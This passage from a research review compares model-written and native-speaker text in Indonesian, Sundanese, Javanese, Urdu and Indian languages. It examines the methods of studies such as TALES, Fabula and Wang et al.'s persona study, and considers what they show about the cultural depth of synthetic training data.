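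FRANZ also checks answers for signs of human-like self-presentation, such as claims to have desires or a personal history. Expressing emotion, validating the user's feelings and showing empathy accounted for nearly all the variation. Answers with an insider stance were more likely to show these three signs, and the strength of the link varied by country and topic.

One interpretation is that the insider tone is a performance, part of the same friendly manner as "I'm so sorry you're going through this". Membership and sympathy would then go together because both make a reply sound like a person. A less interesting explanation is that the two judges responded to the same words. The stance judge's prompt lists "I", "we" and "us" as clues, although it also requires reasons beyond pronouns. Sympathy usually comes in the first person too, so a sentence like "I understand how frustrating that is"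 could count towards both labels, and both judges were the same Llama model. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with judges from a different model family, and varying the emotion in an answer while keeping the first person fixed.

Another of their results fits the idea of a performance a little better. Insider answers were mostly no more or less likely to generalise about a whole nation. If the stance reflected knowledge of how people in a country differ, one might expect fewer sentences that begin "Koreans are". The evidence isn't strong, since real insiders often make sweeping statements about their own people.

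Whichever explanation is right, developers who filter synthetic data for an insider stance with a judge that rewards first-person warmth will keep stories by affectionate narrators and drop many of the others. The invented story about the uncle who scraped his bowl might be dropped because it states hardly any feeling and its narrator doesn't sympathise with anyone. A text like "You know our harvest supper" is more likely to pass, though it contains much less.

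### Models that speak as members

Developers can tell a model who it is instead of accepting its default viewpoint. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They suspected that a model speaking as a member of a group would sound more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. They reasoned that people seldom announce their identity when they write, so a phrase such as "a blind person" in training text is likely to appear in writing about blind people, much of it by sighted people.

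The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each identity and question, the team collected 100 answers from members, 100 from people outside the group who imitated a member, and 100 from each of four models from 2023, including GPT-4. Some questions were about the identity itself, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Others asked for political opinions or whether a message was offensive.

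The team removed explicit identity words from the answers and used an encoder to measure how close the texts were in meaning. They then checked whether a model's answer was closer to the nearest answer from a group member or to the nearest imitation. Because any single measure of similarity can mislead, they used six. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each group on the identity question.

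On that question, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, they were closer in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. Most other groups showed no such consistent pattern. The pattern was also absent when the task was to judge or reword short messages, where identity made little difference to anyone's answer.

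White people have published a great deal, so the result for them seems odd at first. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their race because they take it as the norm, so the people who do write about whiteness are often outsiders. If so, how much a group has written matters less than whether its members label themselves when they write. The same could apply to national cultures, since a Romanian writing for Romanians has little reason to say "as a Romanian".

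Imitating someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration by referring to "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person might well suppose that blindness comes up in every opinion a blind person holds. In the street-crossing study by Arsal and colleagues, sighted people who pretended to be blind also kept to what others would expect. On a lighter question, GPT-4 opened replies as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey", a poor imitation of an insider's tone.

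The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. GPT-4's 100 answers to a question typically fell into only three of the team's five categories. When playing non-binary people, the models repeatedly produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns, whereas one actual participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated". Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve this, because GPT-4's answers turned into nonsense before they became as diverse in meaning as people's.

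The models were from 2023, and the groups were American. Similarity of meaning is also a rough measure, since an answer can resemble the members' answers and still get something important wrong. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in newer models as long as they learn by predicting web text, but make no such claim about models trained on text that records who wrote it. Native-speaker data could provide that record, which is a reason to collect it even if a model could have written the same sentences.

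Some newer evidence suggests that asking a model to predict a cultural insider's answers draws out more of what it knows than asking it to play the insider. Wedgwood and colleagues compared telling a model to answer as a person from a country with asking it to predict how such a person would answer. Prediction worked better for three of their four models and made no real difference for the fourth, Claude. For GPT-5.4, the distance from the real answers was 0.34 with no country named, 0.31 when it played the person and 0.27 when it predicted the person's answer. No prompt could have brought the distance to zero, because each model gave a single answer while people in a country give many. Perhaps a model playing a role still avoids stating opinions that it would attribute to someone else. A developer could try asking for a prediction first and a first-person story afterwards, though the study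 didn't test stories.

Changing how a prompt identifies the speaker can also help. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, reasoning that people's names are attached to what they write themselves. With a few exceptions, the answers for Black men and women moved closer to those of real Black men and women, though a gap remained. The change helped less for White men and women. By the same logic, a prompt about Ioana, who runs a bakery in Cluj, may get better material from a model than one that asks for "a Romanian perspective".

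However, a name can only bring out what people like Ioana have already written. Where a community has published little, the model may write "we" as instructed but describe a supper that could have taken place anywhere.

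## Model-written data compared with data by native speakers

Researchers can check how local a model's writing is by giving the same task to a model and to native speakers. Two studies of Indonesian languages did this, and their results seem to conflict. One found that a model's questions about daily life lacked the cultural depth of native speakers' questions. The other found that the best models' stories were as culturally relevant as those by native speakers.

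### Questions on the same topics

For *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) built three datasets of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, in Indonesian and Sundanese. Indonesian is Indonesia's national language. Sundanese is a language of West Java with 34 million speakers but little digital text.

One dataset started from CommonsenseQA, an English collection with many questions about snow, winter sports or American places. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, rewrote about 2,000 of the questions to suit Indonesia, and Google's translation software turned the results into Sundanese. Filtering left 1,855 questions in each language.

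For another dataset, twelve native speakers from Java and Bali wrote about 1,500 questions per language. All had lived for at least 15 years in a region where people speak the language. They worked from a list of 750 topics and relied on their own knowledge, avoiding web searches and language models as far as possible. The topics were ordinary things such as ducks, lime leaves and harvests, and the person who drew up the list avoided naming particular dishes.

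GPT-4 Turbo wrote the remaining dataset directly in each language from the same 750 topics the native speakers used, which gave 1,063 usable questions in Indonesian and 1,183 in Sundanese. The topics were general words, so any local detail had to come from whoever wrote the question.

The team checked samples of the model's work by hand and counted even a typo as an error. The table gives the percentage of items with no errors:

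| | Indonesian | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|
| Questions adapted from English | 75 | 15 |
| Questions written directly | 69 | 51 |
| Answer options adapted from English | 63 | 39 |
| Answer options written directly | 93 | 59 |

More than half of the faulty questions that the model wrote directly in Indonesian had only typos. Its Sundanese was worse. Awkward sentences were the most common fault in the questions, and nearly a third of the answer sets included options in the wrong language.

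There is no comparable error rate for the native speakers, because checkers sent faulty questions back to them for correction. One of their drafts asked which type of restaurant is the most famous in the world, which has nothing to do with Indonesia. Another asked what people usually do at a railway station, and counted accompanying friends or relatives as the right answer and getting on and off trains as a wrong one. So the error rates show that the model's Sundanese was poor, but not how much worse it was than unedited native writing.

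In the adapted questions, the model had to replace foreign things with local equivalents. Some of its choices were sensible, such as volcanic ash for snow and orangutans for koalas. But it used the komodo so often, even in place of a beaver, that the animal dominated the list of adapted topics. This giant lizard is probably Indonesia's best-known animal abroad, though it lives wild on only a few islands. Zeng and colleagues had warned that models choose well-known cultural symbols when they pick their own topics, and the komodo is a clear example. The questions written from the shared list could not have this problem, because a person had already fixed the topics.

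### The crackers

One of the shared topics was *kerupuk*, the crackers that Indonesians eat with many meals. GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about their usual main ingredient. The options were five kinds of flour, and the right answer was tapioca. A native speaker asked what *kerupuk rambak* is made of. The right answer was animal skin, and the wrong options included rice flour.

The model's question tests whether someone knows what *kerupuk* means, so anyone who has read an encyclopedia entry on it could answer. The native speaker's question tests knowledge of the local kinds, and a reader who relied on that entry might get it wrong, because *rambak* is an exception to the rule that crackers are made from starch.

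The harvest questions differ in a similar way. The model-written question was what people do when the harvest season arrives, and the answer was that they pick the crops, which is true wherever there are farms. The native speaker's question was what villagers do after a good harvest, and the answer was that they hold a *syukuran*, a gathering to give thanks.

Native speakers didn't always write deeper questions. One asked for the highest mountain in Indonesia, which can be found in any atlas. The model's question about mountains was shallower still, about where they are usually found, with "in the highlands" as the answer. On dance, both questions were about which of five dances comes from Bali. Only the Kecak was marked correct in the model's version, although the options also included the Pendet, which the native speaker's answer key gives as Balinese. The team chose these examples as illustrations,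 so they don't show how often the native speakers' questions were deeper.

Word counts offer some broader support. The native speakers used 8,596 different words and the model 6,677. About 65 percent of the model's words also appeared in the native speakers' questions, but only about 40 percent of the native speakers' words appeared in the model's. Only the native speakers used words such as *cimol*, a street snack made from tapioca flour, and *kalis*, which describes dough that has been kneaded enough. These counts need some caution because the native speakers wrote a third more questions, and a larger collection usually contains more different words. The two percentages also imply different numbers of shared words, about 3,400 and 4,400, when the number should be the same.

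Putri and colleagues then had twelve models answer both sets. The models, including one trained mainly on English, generally scored higher on the model-written questions, which suggests that those questions required little local knowledge. The difference was smaller for stronger models. Some of the difference is to be expected, since a model can't write a question about *rambak* crackers if they don't appear in its training data.

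But GPT-4 Turbo answered about 90 percent of a sample of the native speakers' Indonesian questions correctly, so a lack of local knowledge can't be the main reason its own questions were general. It evidently had many local details available that it didn't use in them. When the team removed the answer options, its score fell to 75 percent, mostly because its answers became too general. When asked in Indonesian which dishes people eat with chopsticks, it listed sushi, ramen and other foreign dishes, but not *mie ayam*, Indonesian chicken noodles. When asked where there are many villas, it named Bali, then Tuscany and Provence. The question writers didn't specify Indonesia because they took it for granted. The model answered as if the questions could have come from anywhere, even though they were in Indonesian.

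### Stories in Javanese and Sundanese

*Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) compared stories in Sundanese and in Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers. Each story has four sentences, followed by a right ending and a wrong one. In one story, a woman called Laras drinks *wedang uwuh*, a spiced drink, every evening for her health. In the right ending she enjoys drinking it with her friends, and in the wrong one she avoids it.

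Four native speakers, two for each language, wrote 600 stories per language on 12 subjects such as food, weddings, death and farming. Six models each wrote 1,000 stories per language on the same subjects. The models had more help than GPT-4 Turbo in the other study, because every prompt included five sample stories. The team had translated the samples by hand from Indonesian and adapted them to local life, for example by changing the food.

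Two native speakers then rated 50 stories from each source. The table gives the percentage of stories that both of them accepted as culturally relevant, and the percentage for which both agreed that the right ending was valid and the wrong one clearly wrong. The last row is for stories that software translated from Indonesian and native speakers then corrected and adapted:

| Source | Sundanese: relevant | Sundanese: sound endings | Javanese: relevant | Javanese: sound endings |
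|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 80 | 68 | 96 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92 | 86 | 74 | 92 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78 | 42 | 54 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 56 | 44 | 54 |
| Command R+ | 46 | 28 | 52 | 70 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Native speakers | 96 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Translated and corrected | 14 | 100 | 18 | 100 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did about as well as the native speakers on relevance. Claude led in Javanese by four stories out of 50, too few to show that it was better. Both models wrote less fluently, scoring between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5 compared with 5.0 for the native speakers, and they made more mistakes in the endings.

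Earlier checking, however, partly explains the native speakers' perfect scores for endings. Before the rating, each writer tried to pick the right endings for a colleague's stories, and the team discarded any story for which the writer chose wrongly. That removed only 5 of the 600 Sundanese stories but 71 of the Javanese ones, or about 12 percent. The raters found fault with 4 percent of GPT-4o's unfiltered Javanese endings and 8 percent of Claude's. The two checks were different, but they suggest that the native speakers' first drafts in Javanese may have been no more reliable than the best models'.

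### Relevance and depth

The published version of the study, *Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (2025), concludes that the models' stories match those of native speakers on "cultural fidelity", which is a stronger claim than the ratings support. Raters were instructed to accept a story if it contained norms, values or symbols relevant to the language, so the ratings measured whether such elements appeared. A story about a Sundanese wedding can pass by mentioning a *sawéran*, one of the wedding rituals, even if the model has no other information about the ritual.

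Depth, by contrast, depends on how well the writer knows the things mentioned. The model's question about the main ingredient of crackers is shallow, and Putri and colleagues describe it as general but still relevant. The two studies are compatible because a model can be as good as native speakers at including local things but worse at choosing details that only people familiar with those things would know.

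*Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool developed with writers, reports a case in which the model's cultural detail was relevant but shallow. When one writer asked the model to make a character Muslim, it gave the character "a generic Muslim name" and changed nothing else in the story.

Depth also differs from insider meaning. Anyone can look up what *rambak* is made of, so that fact is cultural knowledge in the terms used earlier. But a writer who doesn't know the local kinds of cracker is unlikely to know what serving one kind rather than another implies about a host.

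The low score of the translated stories also shows how little the relevance score indicates about who wrote a story. Raters accepted fewer than one in five of these stories as relevant, even though native speakers had corrected the language and replaced names, buildings and food with local ones. The stories came from an existing Indonesian collection, whereas the models and the native writers had all worked from a list of subjects such as weddings and traditional games. Using that list seems to have affected the relevance score more than who wrote the story.

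A third of the native speakers' Javanese stories failed the relevance check. This may partly be because the raters often disagreed about relevance in Javanese, and a story counted only if both accepted it. But native speakers may also write about Javanese life without marking it as Javanese. A story about a boy who oversleeps and misses his lift to school could be true to life in a Javanese village and contain no recognisable symbol of Java. If so, the measure penalises writers for assuming shared knowledge, which is part of an insider stance. A model told to write something Javanese is more likely to include such symbols.

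The format also made it hard for native speakers to write as insiders. The guidelines gave them the story about Laras as an example to follow, and it explains that *wedang uwuh* is a traditional drink from Yogyakarta made from fragrant spices, which few Javanese readers would need to be told. The requirement for one clearly right ending also rules out ambiguity. The invented story about the uncle who scraped his bowl would fail because his family never agreed on what the mother meant by filling it again. The stories native speakers write under these rules may be much closer to a model's than their ordinary stories would be.

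A model can also avoid mistakes by including few local details, so counting errors alone would make such a model look good. *TALES* (2025) examined stories that models wrote about India. Llama 3.3 70B made few cultural errors per story, but its stories also had the fewest cultural details.

### One story and a thousand

The word counts for the Javanese and Sundanese stories are more informative than those for the Indonesian questions because the models wrote more than the native speakers did. The native speakers used 4,693 different words in about 600 Sundanese stories, while Claude 3 Opus used 3,898 and GPT-4o 3,444 in 1,000. In Javanese, the native speakers also used a larger vocabulary in about half as many stories. A large vocabulary isn't always a good sign, though. Mixtral had the largest vocabulary of the six models, partly because it used many loanwords, and nearly all its stories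 were unusable.

Pranida and colleagues also measured variety within short stretches of text by counting the different words in a window that moves along it. GPT-4o matched the native speakers in Javanese and was only slightly behind in Sundanese. Each of its stories was about as varied as one of theirs, but across a thousand stories, GPT-4o's repeated one another more than the native speakers' did.

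The most common pair of words across all the models' stories was *pak Budi*, or "Mr Budi", followed by a phrase meaning "really happy". The models used hardly any forms of address beyond *Pak* and *Bu*, roughly "Mr" and "Mrs". Javanese has speech levels that reflect the relative standing of the people talking, so the choice of words can show whether a son-in-law is being respectful or rude. None of the four ratings specifically measured whether a story used these levels correctly.

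### What the training results can show

To test whether the stories were useful for training, the team used them to train XLM-R, a small multilingual model, to pick the right ending. Guessing would score about 50 percent. XLM-R's average accuracy across both languages and all the test stories was 72.7 percent with GPT-4o's stories, 72.0 with Claude's and 69.4 with stories machine-translated from Indonesian. It was only 56.6 percent with Gemma's stories and 54.9 with Mixtral's, so the choice of model mattered more than whether the stories were generated or translated.

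The advantage of model-written data also depended on the test. On the native speakers' Javanese stories, models trained on GPT-4o's stories scored 83.7 percent and those trained on translated stories scored 65.7 percent. On translated Javanese stories, training on translations worked better, scoring 70.5 percent compared with 63.6 percent for GPT-4o's stories. In both cases the better training set covered the same subjects as the test, which probably explains much of the difference.

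The Javanese test is also a weak measure of cultural understanding. An untrained method that picks the ending sharing the most words with the rest of the story scored 72.4 percent on the native speakers' stories, higher than the model trained on translations.

When the team trained a larger Indonesian model to write the endings itself, no version of the model consistently scored best on automatic metrics. People who compared the endings slightly preferred those from the version trained on Claude's stories to those from the version trained on translations.

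The published version adds that model-written data did better than human-written training data, but the human-written stories were in Indonesian, not Javanese or Sundanese, and there were half as many of them. The team used the Javanese and Sundanese stories by native speakers only for testing, and Putri and colleagues likewise kept the native speakers' questions for testing. Neither study therefore compares training on native text with training on model-written text in the same language. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) makes that kind of comparison and found that human-labelled data did better by up to 10 percent in low- and medium-resource languages, but its tasks were sorting texts into categories, not writing about a culture.

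### Newer models and other languages

The models in both Indonesian studies date from 2023 and 2024. Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested later models in Urdu in *Multilingual in Name Only?*. In November 2025 they had GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek 3.1 write 93 stories from 31 titles. The prompt asked for 2,000 words in a Pakistani cultural context, and native speakers marked the errors.

The stories read smoothly but contained mistakes that a Pakistani writer would be unlikely to make. Urdu has different words for a mother's mother and a father's mother, and a DeepSeek story used the wrong one during a visit to the mother's family. In another story, a wife called her husband "son". A rickshaw driver said "gas station" instead of "petrol pump", and in one story a Muslim character was cremated, although Muslims bury their dead. Mistakes about Pakistani life were a small share of all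 the errors, and many of them concerned facts that these models would almost certainly get right if asked, so the models may struggle to apply what they know throughout a long story.

Adeeba and colleagues also gave 15 of the stories to GPT-5.5 to correct. It fixed about 90 percent of the errors in grammar, spelling and spacing but left in the cremation and the gas station, and they conclude that a modern model can't repair cultural mistakes like these. The experiment doesn't show this, because they asked the model to correct only language errors and meaningless sentences, and to change single words where possible.

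Some of the titles came from famous Urdu stories, so the models' stories could be compared with human writing. In Ismat Chughtai's *Lihaaf* ("The Quilt"), from 1942, the quilt is a metaphor for hidden lesbian desire. Given the same title, Qwen wrote a story about a quilt and used the word 35 times. Saadat Hasan Manto's *Thanda Gosht* ("Cold Meat") is about the trauma of the Partition of India, but a model given that title wrote a story about cold meat. In eight of nine comparisons, the models repeated the title more often than the original author did, in one case almost 13 times as often.

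This comparison is unfair to the models, because Chughtai chose a title for a story she wanted to tell, while Qwen was given only the title. A Pakistani given the same prompt might also write about a quilt, but one who had read Chughtai would know what the title calls to mind and could play on it or avoid it. Geertz compared understanding other people to catching an allusion, and the models seem to have missed one here. A fairer test would be to pay Pakistani writers to work from the same titles.

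The models' stories were also unusually friendly. More than half of those by GPT-5.1 and Qwen had no hostile relationships between characters. For seven titles that the models used in both languages, 81 percent of non-neutral relationships were positive in Urdu, compared with 64 percent in English. The study has no such figures for Urdu stories by people, so we can't tell how far the models' stories differ from native writing in this respect. But if models tend to write friendlier stories about less familiar places, their data will lack the feuds and slights through which people show what a custom means.

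Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, gave people and models the most closely matched tasks. They took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries and used software to translate each into 14 languages. Three people read each version and each wrote the moral of the story, which gave 588 morals. Models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the reader's country.

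Within a language, the morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for stories were closer to people's morals than people's were to one another. The models' morals seem to fall in the middle of the range of readers' answers. But across languages, the models' morals were much more alike than people's. The word "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals for one story. For a Korean novel, Gemini wrote in German that one must make sacrifices for others, while a German reader wrote that fate takes strange paths. The models' morals also tended towards security and kindness, which most cultures rate highly, and seldom mentioned power or pleasure, on which cultures differ more.

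The morals that people wrote hardly differed by culture either, so this result doesn't show that models erase cultures. Two people who wrote in the same language agreed only slightly more than two who wrote in different ones. Most of the variety missing from the models' morals was therefore between individuals. That still matters for training data, because people in the same village can draw opposite lessons from the same story. Readers in the study nevertheless preferred GPT-4o's morals to the ones people wrote.

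The gap between models and native speakers has narrowed by some measures but not others. Models now make fewer language errors in many languages, and GPT-5.5's corrections suggest that they can fix most of the remaining errors in Urdu. They still do worse in smaller languages. In *TALES*, stories in low-resource Indian languages had four times as many cultural misrepresentations as those in English. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found clear differences in quality between Icelandic tests that people had written or translated and tests made by models or translation software, especially where nobody had checked the output.

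There is less evidence about depth. The Urdu stories suggest that models of late 2025 still made mistakes about everyday life, but there are no matching stories by Pakistanis to measure the gap against. None of these studies included writing by the strongest models of late 2026. Repeating the Indonesian comparison with one of them would be cheap, but it would need new topics and new questions by native speakers. The old ones have been public since 2024, so a new model that produced a question about *rambak* crackers might be reproducing the native speaker's question from its training data.

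## What members of a culture say about model-written text

Researchers can compare a model's text with native writing to find how they differ, but only readers from the culture can say which differences matter to them. Critics of outsider models cite the texts these readers reject, and defenders cite the texts they accept. How far the readers' judgments settle the question depends on who the readers are and what researchers ask them.

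### What Indian readers marked as wrong

The team behind *TALES* asked people in India to decide what should count as a misrepresentation. It had GPT-4 write English stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in the places its participants came from. Nine people discussed the stories in groups of three. Another 15 read theirs alone, highlighting whatever seemed wrong and explaining why. The researchers sorted the comments into seven categories:

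| Category | Example that a participant objected to |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, which only the bride and groom wear |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for one couple's wedding |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee |
| Oversimplification | A dish is called "Kolkata fish curry" instead of by its own name |
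| Factual error | The desert begins at the edge of Jodhpur |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | *Phuphaji*, the husband of a father's sister, means "aunt" |
| Logical error | A passenger on a school bus gets a paper ticket |

The clichés bothered readers even when they were accurate. One didn't understand why a story kept mentioning jasmine. Another said of the stories' reliance on famous customs, "I would say the writer is not from India".

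For the main study, six models wrote 540 stories of about 1,000 words each, in English and 13 Indian languages. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest of mid-2025. The team hired 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages, and each of them marked the errors in five stories set in a place they knew well. They found at least one misrepresentation in 88 percent of the stories, and an average of 5.4 per story, or about one in every five sentences.

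The 88 percent figure includes spelling mistakes and plot holes, so it is less damning than it sounds. Language errors were the most common kind outside English, and they explain much of the fourfold rise in errors in low-resource languages. Cultural inaccuracies were less frequent in those languages than in English, at 0.4 per story compared with 0.8, probably because the stories mentioned fewer culturally specific things.

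Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more error each than stories set in cities of over a million, and cultural and factual mistakes increased the most. Most cultural inaccuracies concerned social practices. Readers also marked many errors about food, but fewer about history or kinship.

The readers also rated how relatable each story was, from 1 to 5, giving an average of 3.25. Stories with more errors tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was weak (−0.27). Llama 3.3's stories had 3.5 errors each and a rating of 3.3. Gemini's had slightly more errors, 3.9, but a rating of 4.1. Gemini's stories also contained almost twice as many culturally specific items as Llama's, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Readers may forgive a few mistakes when they recognise much of the rest of the story.

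None of the 540 stories was by an Indian writer, so we can't tell how many errors the same readers would have marked in one that was. The readers had also just spent an hour learning to spot misrepresentations, so they would probably have found some in any story.

### Knowing a fact and still getting it wrong

*TALES* then tested whether the models knew the facts they had got wrong in the stories. GPT-4.1 turned the marked errors into questions that make sense without the story. One reader had objected to a story that served *pakhala*, a fermented rice dish from Odisha, at a wedding feast. The resulting question was which of three Odia dishes people don't typically serve at a wedding feast. Sixty-one people checked and corrected the questions, which left 1,683.

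On average, the six models answered 77 percent of the English questions and 60 percent of the Indian-language questions correctly. They did about as well on questions drawn from their own mistakes, averaging 76 and 60 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 78 percent of the English questions about its own errors. So a model that gets a detail wrong in an English story, such as a dish, can usually pick the right answer when asked about it.

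This probably overstates what the models know. About 43 percent of the English questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, so lucky guesses helped. A question about wedding dishes also alerts the model to the problem, whereas a writer has to notice it unaided. Someone who has been to many weddings in Odisha doesn't need to check whether *pakhala* belongs at one, because she wouldn't think of serving it. The models still got two in five questions wrong in the Indian languages, so missing knowledge is still part of the explanation.

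The result supports the view that an outsider can learn to write insider meanings, since much of the relevant knowledge is already in the model. But a developer needs that knowledge to appear in the stories. The developer could have the model list every custom in its draft, question itself about each one and then revise. *TALES* didn't test this method, which might catch the *pakhala* but would probably miss the jasmine, since the jasmine isn't a factual error.

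### What people name when someone asks about their culture

*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked people in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" of their culture they considered most important. The study therefore began with what people mention unprompted, whereas readers who correct a story can respond only to what the model put in it.

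A model sorted the answers into 11 categories, and each country's profile included each category's share of the mentions. Buildings and physical spaces had the largest share in every country, averaging 45 percent. Customs averaged 14 percent, food 7 percent, values and beliefs 7 percent, and religious rituals 3 percent. Some differences between countries were large. For example, ways of communicating made up 14 percent of the South Korean mentions but under 1 percent of the Indian ones.

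The team then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each write 425 descriptions of every country, in response to prompts such as "Tell me about" the country. A judge model recorded which categories appeared in each description. A category's share in the model's profile is

share = (descriptions that mention the category) ÷ (total mentions of all categories).

Gemini's profile was closest to people's in six of the nine countries, and GPT-4o's was closest in France, Italy and Mexico. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest model tested, had the least similar profile in every country. GPT-4o and Claude matched people less well the further a country's culture was from that of the United States, though nine countries is a small sample for establishing a trend. Gemini showed no such trend.

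MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues argue that the models describe cultures with a "tourist gaze", focusing on what strikes visitors and missing what matters to residents. Their own survey fits this argument poorly, because residents named monuments more than anything else, including the Colosseum, the Berlin Wall and the Borobudur temple, and seldom mentioned values. One French respondent listed the baguette, the beret and snails.

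Their other main finding is that the models give every part of a culture similar weight, but this is partly because the models write longer answers. A survey answer can be two words long, while a model's description may run to several paragraphs and touch on most of the categories. If a typical description mentions eight categories, none can make up more than 12.5 percent of the total, even if it appears in every description. Buildings could therefore never reach 45 percent. All three models would fall short in much the same way, so the correlation of about 0.97 between their errors is weak evidence of a shared cultural bias. A fairer test would ask the models the survey question and limit them to answers as short as people's.

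The survey is still a useful warning that members' own lists of what matters can read like a guidebook. The question mentions "artifacts" first, which may have brought monuments to mind. People may also have answered as they would answer a stranger. An Italian who names the Colosseum in a survey might give her sister a quite different answer about what she would miss after moving abroad. Levy and Hollan's two ways of questioning a Tahitian man differ in the same way.

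### One plot for 236 countries

A story can also have a foreign structure even if it contains no mistakes. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The prompt gave only a length and a nationality, as in "a 1500 word potential Norwegian story".

They found the same plot almost everywhere. Someone who lives in a small town or returns to one discovers that the community is losing its traditions, and organises an event to restore them. In one Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old dances, so the heroine holds a festival and teaches them. In the Norwegian stories, a forest spirit often warns a young woman that her village has lost its balance with nature. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines", and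 23 of the American titles begin with "The Last Train".

Rettberg and Wigers, who work at the University of Bergen, point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero Askeladden, the "Ash Lad", leaves an oppressive family, beats his opponents with cheerful tricks, and wins the princess and half the kingdom. He never considers going home or organising a festival there.

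A folktale is a questionable standard of comparison, since a Norwegian writing today might not use Askeladden's plot either, and nobody asked any Norwegians to write from the same prompt. Asking for a national story may also encourage nostalgia. The two researchers read only four countries' stories closely, though they sampled many others and discussed some with colleagues who knew the countries, so the claim about all 236 rests partly on word counts. Even so, these objections don't easily explain the repetition within each country's stories, which a reader marking errors in one story at a time would never notice.

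Plot matters for insider meaning because it determines how conflicts end. In many of the Israeli and Palestinian stories, neighbours overcome hostility through a festival, a shared artwork or stories about their heritage. If this model wrote about the uncle who scraped his bowl, it would probably have him and his brother make up at a village fair.

Professional writers who tried *Fabula*, Google DeepMind's writing tool, had similar complaints. The study drew on interviews and writing sessions with 42 people, mostly writers, producers and academics. A professor of literature contrasted Aristotle's *Poetics*, which emphasises cause and effect, with the *Natya Shastra*, an ancient Sanskrit treatise on performance that approaches plot more through emotion. Participants warned that non-Western traditions could end up as decoration on a Western structure.

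The tool itself is partly responsible, because its planner draws on Western screenwriting manuals. But GPT-4o-mini had no planner and reused one plot anyway.

Some writers complained that the characters were too nice. One wanted an older woman to be "sassy", like Central Asian women the writer knew, but the model kept making her bland. Another couldn't get it to write an evil mother. These complaints fit the unusually friendly Urdu stories that Adeeba and colleagues found. They are also more specific than a general charge of inauthenticity, so a developer could check them by measuring how often families in a model's stories quarrel and whether they always reconcile.

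### How reliable the readers are

One participant in the *Fabula* study said that "someone from the culture itself" should do the evaluation. But members of a culture differ, and researchers tend to reach some more easily than others. The 24 people whose comments produced the *TALES* categories belonged to one academic institution, and their average age was about 24. The 108 later readers were more varied, with 38 from places with fewer than 100,000 people, though all had done similar work before and had passed interviews on their language skills. Most of the *Fabula* participants were based in Britain.

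A reader's background can affect which details they judge to be wrong. One *TALES* participant objected to a character's "quick dip in the well" because wells hold drinking water and are usually too deep for bathing. But children in parts of rural India swim in large farm wells, so a reader from a farming village might not have objected.

Only one person marked each story in the main *TALES* study, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. The closest evidence comes from the question bank, where two people checked some of the questions separately. They agreed 82 percent of the time on whether the expected answer was correct, but only 69 percent of the time on whether the question had a single right answer. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time.

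Raters agreed more closely in Guo and colleagues' CARE dataset, which leaves out controversial topics. *Fabula* reports agreement of 0.46 on which of two screenplays people preferred, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These measures aren't directly comparable, but it would make sense for people to agree less about taste than about facts.

An LLM judge costs less than human readers, but its ratings may not match theirs. GPT-4o and native speakers rated the same items from *UPDESH*, a synthetic dataset for Indian languages, on a three-point scale. They agreed 96 to 98 percent of the time on toxicity, but only 45 to 60 percent of the time on fluency and on whether a character stayed consistent throughout a conversation.

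The toxicity figure is less impressive than it looks because the texts came from harmless topics, and a judge that called everything clean would have done about as well. The low figures are harder to interpret. The native speakers gave nearly everything the top mark, so most of the disagreements were probably cases where GPT-4o was stricter. Either GPT-4o failed to recognise natural Assamese or Punjabi, or the speakers were lenient. The figures can't show which, because they compare the speakers with GPT-4o and not with each other.

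GPT-4o's judgments were closer to those of native speakers in CARE, where it had human-written answers for comparison. A developer who generates stories usually has no human-written text like this to give the judge.

*Fabula* builds a judge for stories from 63 guidelines, taken mainly from books on the craft of fiction. The judge's preferences correlated well with people's, at 0.83. But two of the guidelines are that a story should have a clear climax and that its ending should greatly reduce the audience's uncertainty. The story about the uncle would lose marks because his family never agrees on what happened. Filtering a dataset with this judge could remove the stories whose meaning members still argue about.

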